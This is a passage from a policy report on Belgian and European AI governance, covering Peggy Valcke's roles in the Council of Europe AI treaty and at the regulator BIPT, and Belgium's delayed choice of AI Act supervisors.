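Some features of the centre reduce this risk. Its researchers work for universities, so a minister who disliked a report could not simply fire them. Three institutions share the centre, which makes it harder to put pressure on any one of them. It can also find money elsewhere, as the EU support for the UNESCO project shows. These features don't protect a researcher whose next contract depends on the grant. At federal level, Belgium took a more formal approach in May 2024 by creating an advisory committee on data and AI ethics, which the OECD describes as independent.

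Disclosure is another safeguard. *AI in Vlaanderen*, a paper on AI in Flanders by De Moor, De Vos and colleagues, opens with a note that all five authors, including the centre's Rob Heyman, take part in the Flemish AI programme. Readers can take that into account, but the note also suggests that Flemish AI experts with no stake in the plan may be hard to find.

The centre's published advice gives only weak evidence either way. The centre directed its sharpest criticism, on the hierarchy of rights, at the European Commission. It has been milder towards the Flemish government. The call for a backbone implies that the existing principles were not enough, but it appears in a text that a Flemish agency helped to produce. The staff may hold back, or they may be franker in meetings than in print. A published report opposing a Flemish AI project that ministers wanted to continue would be clearer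 evidence.

The government has not measured the centre's influence either. Van der Graaf and colleagues reported that the people they interviewed were positive about the centre and that it had made progress towards its goals. But their evaluation focused on the research programme, and they left open whether the centre had improved professionals' knowledge of AI. They also found that the goals of the whole AI plan were relatively easy to achieve because they were so general. Almost any activity would meet the official aim, which was to "give an impulse" to digitalisation.

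Flanders has used a better test for another subsidised research centre, the Steunpunt WVG, which studies welfare, health and family policy. The *Beleidsevaluatie SWVG IV* (2025) examines whether policymakers used the Steunpunt's findings or advice in policy documents and decisions. The evaluators surveyed the chairs of its steering groups and studied individual cases. EWI could apply the same method to the Knowledge Centre, starting with the six points on AI governance, because Digitaal Vlaanderen could say which points it had adopted and whether it would have done so without the centre's advice.

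## Valcke's part in Belgian and European AI governance

Valcke has done her own AI policy work mainly at the Council of Europe and, since January 2024, at the telecom regulator BIPT. Her name is not on the centre's white paper feedback or its prototyping report.

### A treaty on AI and human rights

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU and best known for the European Convention on Human Rights. In 2019 it set up a committee, CAHAI, to examine whether AI needed its own treaty. A second committee, CAI, took over in 2022 and negotiated the treaty. Valcke was a vice-chair of CAHAI and became head of the Belgian delegation in CAI, according to the International Institute of Communications, a policy forum for the communications industry.

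Valcke probably had more influence over how the discussions went as vice-chair, because a vice-chair helps run the committee on behalf of all its members. As head of delegation she spoke only for the Belgian government, so she probably had more responsibility for what Belgium said.

CAHAI finished in December 2021 with a list of elements for a possible treaty. CAI agreed on a text in March 2024, and the Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers adopted it on 17 May, four months after Valcke joined BIPT.

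The treaty is called the Framework Convention on AI because it sets general obligations and lets each state choose the laws to meet them. It covers AI systems from design to retirement, wherever they could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its principles include human dignity, transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability.

If a public employment office ranks job seekers with a tool like our firm's, the state must make sure that someone assesses the tool's risks before and during use, and that the office documents how it works. A job seeker must be able to get enough information to contest a decision that relied substantially on the ranking, and must also be able to complain to an authority. If a type of system turns out to be incompatible with human rights, the state must consider a moratorium or ban. It must also report to the other parties on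 what it has done, within two years of joining and regularly after that.

The treaty has no court of its own, so enforcement depends on national authorities and pressure from other states. It doesn't cover national defence, and states don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still respect international law.

The main dispute in the negotiations was over how far the treaty should cover private companies. Everyone accepted that it should cover public authorities and companies acting on their behalf. The United States, an observer, resisted extending the same obligations to the rest of the private sector, while the European Commission and many human rights organisations wanted to extend them.

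There was a practical case for the narrower treaty. Human rights treaties traditionally bind states, and a text that the United States could sign would cover the country where many of the largest AI companies are based. The objection was that private companies build most AI systems and use many of those that affect people's lives. An applicant ranked last by our firm's tool is no better off with a private employer than with a public one.

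Under the compromise in Article 3, every state must address the risks from private companies, either by applying the treaty's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", and must declare which it will do. "Appropriate" can be interpreted broadly, so people in different countries may get quite different protection from the same treaty.

It is hard to find a distinct Belgian position in this dispute. From November 2022 the European Commission negotiated for the EU on matters within the EU's powers, under a mandate from the member states, which left Belgium little room for a separate position on private companies. Valcke's official biographies list her posts but not what she argued for, so Article 3 can't be counted as either her achievement or her concession.

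The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and six other European states signed that day. Canada, Japan and Switzerland followed in early 2025. A signature alone does not bind a state. The treaty enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. It is unclear whether the treaty had reached that threshold by December 2026.

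Agreements that the EU concludes also bind its member states, so Belgium doesn't need to ratify the treaty separately to be bound by it. The Commission intends to implement the treaty through the AI Act, which already applies to private companies. The treaty would therefore add little to our firm's current duties.

### Adviser to Věra Jourová

In 2022 and 2023 Valcke was also a personal adviser to Věra Jourová, the European Commission's vice-president for values and transparency. BIPT gives these dates but does not say what she advised on. She may have advised on AI, because the EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act at the time. Media law is at least as likely, because in September 2022 the Commission proposed the European Media Freedom Act, which protects media pluralism, the subject of Valcke's doctorate.

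### Why Belgium has no AI supervisor yet

Market surveillance authorities already checked goods like toys and radio equipment before the AI Act extended such checks to AI systems. If a rejected applicant complained about our firm's ranking tool, such an authority could ask the supplier for its technical documentation and check it against the Act. It could then order the supplier to correct the tool or take it off the market, and impose a fine. For most breaches the maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is lower for a small firm.

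Each country also needs a notifying authority to approve and monitor the organisations that test certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. The authority doesn't inspect the systems itself.

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint both. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks the Act's implementation, only nine of the 27 had done so by 17 June 2026, and Belgium was one of six that had appointed neither. The European Commission had listed such delays among the problems threatening the Act's application when it proposed the Digital Omnibus.

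The Belgian government's 2025-2029 coalition agreement assigns enforcement of the AI Act to BIPT. In its annual report for 2025, BIPT said it expected to be formally designated as notifying authority and as "central and coordination authority" for market surveillance. There is no clear sign that this had happened by December 2026, when the Act's first bans had applied for almost two years and its transparency duties for four months.

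Belgium's division of powers helps explain why this is slow. The federal parliament can give BIPT tasks in telecoms and product safety, but the communities are responsible for media and education, where AI systems are also used. A federal regulator therefore cannot simply take over cases such as a school that grades pupils with AI or a broadcaster that publishes deepfakes.

BIPT has already gone through this with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The federal government and the communities signed a cooperation agreement on 3 May 2024, almost three months after the law had become fully applicable. BIPT coordinates the work and shares the cases with three media regulators, one for each language community, with each regulator acting within its own powers. According to BIPT's *DSA annual report 2025*, the arrangement only received its formal institutional basis in early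 January 2025.

A federal law alone might not settle the matter either. In 2022 parliament gave BIPT the power to settle payment disputes between press publishers and online services. Opponents challenged that power before the Constitutional Court, and BIPT describes the power's future as uncertain. An AI company facing a large fine would have good reason to try the same argument, so it is worth taking the time to reach an agreement with the communities first.

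The delay extends beyond AI. The EU's Data Act, on access to and use of data, has applied since 12 September 2025. Federal ministers approved a preliminary draft law to make BIPT the Act's supervisor on 27 March 2026, according to the Belgian Council of Ministers' *Uitvoering van de Europese dataverordening* (2026).

BIPT has nevertheless started preparing. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives' *Note de politique générale* (2026), a minister's policy note of 26 January, sets out plans for BIPT to build on its existing surveillance of radio equipment and acquire the technical and legal expertise that AI requires. BIPT has also opened a laboratory where technicians test internet-connected products.

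### A telecom regulator or a data protection authority

Member states are largely free to choose the type of authority, and their choices differ widely. The table gives the Future of Life Institute's overview of June 2026, except for Germany, where the new law took effect on 29 July, according to Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring*.

| Country | Main authority or authorities | Status |
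|---|---|---|
| Germany | Telecom and network regulator | Appointed |
| Italy | Cybersecurity agency | Appointed |
| Ireland | 15 existing bodies | Appointed |
| Luxembourg | Data protection authority | Proposed |
| Netherlands | Ten sectoral bodies, coordinated by the data protection authority and the digital infrastructure inspectorate | Proposed |
| Belgium | BIPT | Expected |

BIPT's experience regulating products is the best argument for choosing it. Much of the AI Act's method comes from product safety law. BIPT staff already check whether connected devices meet EU requirements, work with customs to stop unsafe ones, and order measures against sellers. Since August 2025 they have also checked some of these devices for cybersecurity and privacy. In January 2026 the government was planning to let BIPT's inspectors collect equipment samples under a false identity.

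This experience is less useful for a tool that ranks job applicants. A laboratory can measure whether a phone transmits on the wrong frequency, but finding out whether a ranking disadvantages women or people of foreign origin requires statistics, knowledge of labour law and a judgement about discrimination. A data protection authority is more used to weighing people's rights, and most systems that assess individuals process their personal data anyway.

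The Dutch government gave this kind of expertise more weight. The Tweede Kamer's *Verbinding in het toezicht via coordinatie, expertise en infrastructuur* (2026) sets out a plan under which the data protection authority would supervise prohibited practices, transparency duties and many high-risk uses, including recruitment. If Belgium followed that model, privacy specialists rather than BIPT would supervise our firm's ranking tool.

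Belgium's data protection authority investigated a chat app that used large language models and persuaded the American company behind it to change its privacy practices and appoint a permanent representative in the EU, according to act legal's *Belgian DPA annual report 2025*.

Its procedures, however, face legal problems. According to the same summary, the Market Court, which hears appeals against the authority's decisions, ruled in 25 cases in 2025 and annulled 13 of the decisions in whole or in part. Companies tend to appeal the decisions they think they can overturn, so this doesn't mean that half of the authority's work is unsound. The Constitutional Court also ruled in September 2025 that parliament, not the authority, must set the essential rules on matters such as the handling of complaints. The existing rules can stay in effect until 31 December 2026. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives'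 *Wetsontwerp tot wijziging van de wet van 3 december 2017* (2026) shows that on 9 November the government submitted a bill to replace them and asked for urgent treatment. It would be awkward to give the authority a second large law to enforce while its rules are being replaced.

Several sectoral bodies would bring the most specialised knowledge, since a medicines agency knows more about a diagnostic system than BIPT does. But companies worry about dealing with too many authorities. FEDIL, Luxembourg's industry federation, counted ten in its government's bill and asked for a single market surveillance authority and a single notifying authority. FEDIL has a stake in this because it represents companies that the authorities would supervise, but its point applies especially to small firms, and small Belgian firms could hardly keep track of ten regulators.

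The AI Act rules out completely centralised supervision. Financial supervisors normally oversee the high-risk AI that banks use in their financial services, and existing product authorities keep their role for AI in products such as medical devices. Each country must assign AI in policing, migration and the courts to its data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions of independence.

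This makes BIPT a sensible coordinator for Belgium. It has done the same job for the Digital Services Act, and it can be companies' first point of contact. It is a weaker choice as the only judge of recruitment or welfare systems. The law that appoints it should give the data protection authority and the equality bodies a formal say in those cases, rather than let BIPT decide when to consult them.

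### Valcke at BIPT and her published views

A chairman and three ordinary members run BIPT, on six-year terms that began in January 2024. Valcke is responsible for legal affairs, staff and network security, according to BIPT's *The Council*. Her colleague Bernardo Herman oversees the monitoring and consumer departments, including work on the Digital Services Act.

BIPT has not publicly assigned responsibility for the AI Act to either Valcke or Herman. Herman's monitoring department seems more likely to get it, since BIPT wants to build on its surveillance of radio equipment. Valcke could still be closely involved. Her legal department would normally help prepare decisions and defend them in court, and as the member responsible for staff, she will probably help recruit the AI inspectors.

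Valcke's views on regulation are easiest to trace in texts she co-signed. The earliest important one is AI4People, the 2018 ethical framework, which she signed as a scholar with twelve co-authors. It warns against misuse of AI, but also against underuse, where fear or overreaction makes a society miss out on benefits. A year later, Flemish ministers made a similar point when they complained that ethical debates dwell on harms.

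AI4People makes twenty recommendations. One is a new EU agency to evaluate and supervise AI products and services, perhaps modelled on the European Medicines Agency. Others include audits of AI systems and ways to compensate people they harm. The paper is a joint text, so it doesn't show how strongly Valcke felt about each proposal, and she may have changed her mind since.

EU legislators chose a different structure. The AI Office in the European Commission supervises general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. National supervision has advantages, because a Belgian inspector can read our firm's documents in Dutch, knows Belgian employment law and can visit the office. But a central agency would have pooled scarce expertise, treated a supplier the same way in every country and spared Belgium much of the argument about who should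 do the work. Only nine countries were ready ten months after the deadline, which arguably strengthens the case for the 2018 proposal.

Valcke's most recent statement on the subject is the foreword to BIPT's annual report for 2025, which she signed with the three other Council members. They write that the new tasks under the AI Act and other EU laws "will require a staff reinforcement". BIPT had 228 employees at the time. The case for more staff is strong, because BIPT is due to take on several new laws at once and its current specialists work mostly on telecoms and post.

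The government accepts that BIPT needs more staff but has not decided who will pay for them. BIPT's main income is the annual fees from auctioned radio spectrum. Once it knows the extent of its new tasks, it will look into charging the digital companies it supervises, according to the Belgian Chamber of Representatives. Telecom operators could reasonably object to paying for the supervision of recruitment software, and so could small AI suppliers to paying a new fee.

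### Scholar, negotiator and regulator

Valcke has held several of these posts at the same time. An International Institute of Communications page describes her as a BIPT Council member, a part-time full professor at KU Leuven, co-director of CiTiP and head of the Belgian delegation in CAI. The page is undated but must be from 2024 or later. Her post at BIPT is full-time.

Belgium is a small country with few specialists in AI law, so it gains a good deal from this combination of roles. Someone who has followed the treaty since the first meetings knows why its vaguer phrases are there. Someone who combines academic research with work at a regulator can spot problems with a rule before the first court case and teach students how enforcement works in practice.

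Of Valcke's roles, that of negotiator is the hardest to reconcile with BIPT's independence, because a head of delegation represents the government, while a regulator must be able to decide against its wishes. Belgium takes some care to keep the two functions separate, with one federal minister making the laws on telecoms and digitalisation and another responsible for BIPT and its independence, according to a policy text from the Belgian Chamber of Representatives. The conflict is limited, though, because the treaty sets obligations for states and does not decide cases against particular companies. BIPT also regularly represents Belgium in international organisations, such as the Universal Postal Union, so Valcke's double role is not unusual there.

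In 2022 and 2023 Valcke represented Belgium in the treaty talks while advising a vice-president of the Commission, which was negotiating on behalf of the EU. Where Belgium and the Commission agreed, her contacts probably made coordination easier. If Belgium had wanted to oppose the Commission on the private sector, she would have been in an uncomfortable position.

The university connection could matter more once BIPT starts enforcing the AI Act, because CiTiP is the Knowledge Centre's legal partner. If our firm followed one of the centre's guides and BIPT later found the advice wrong, a Council member who co-directs CiTiP would be judging a mistake that her own research group may have helped to cause. The same difficulty would arise if BIPT investigated an AI system that researchers at KU Leuven or imec had helped to develop.

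BIPT can foresee these situations and prepare for them. Valcke could stay out of cases that involve the university, imec or the centre's guidance and leave her three colleagues to decide them. BIPT already lists freedom from conflicts of interest among its values. If it published its members' outside posts and the cases they withdraw from, companies and complainants could check whether it avoids such conflicts.
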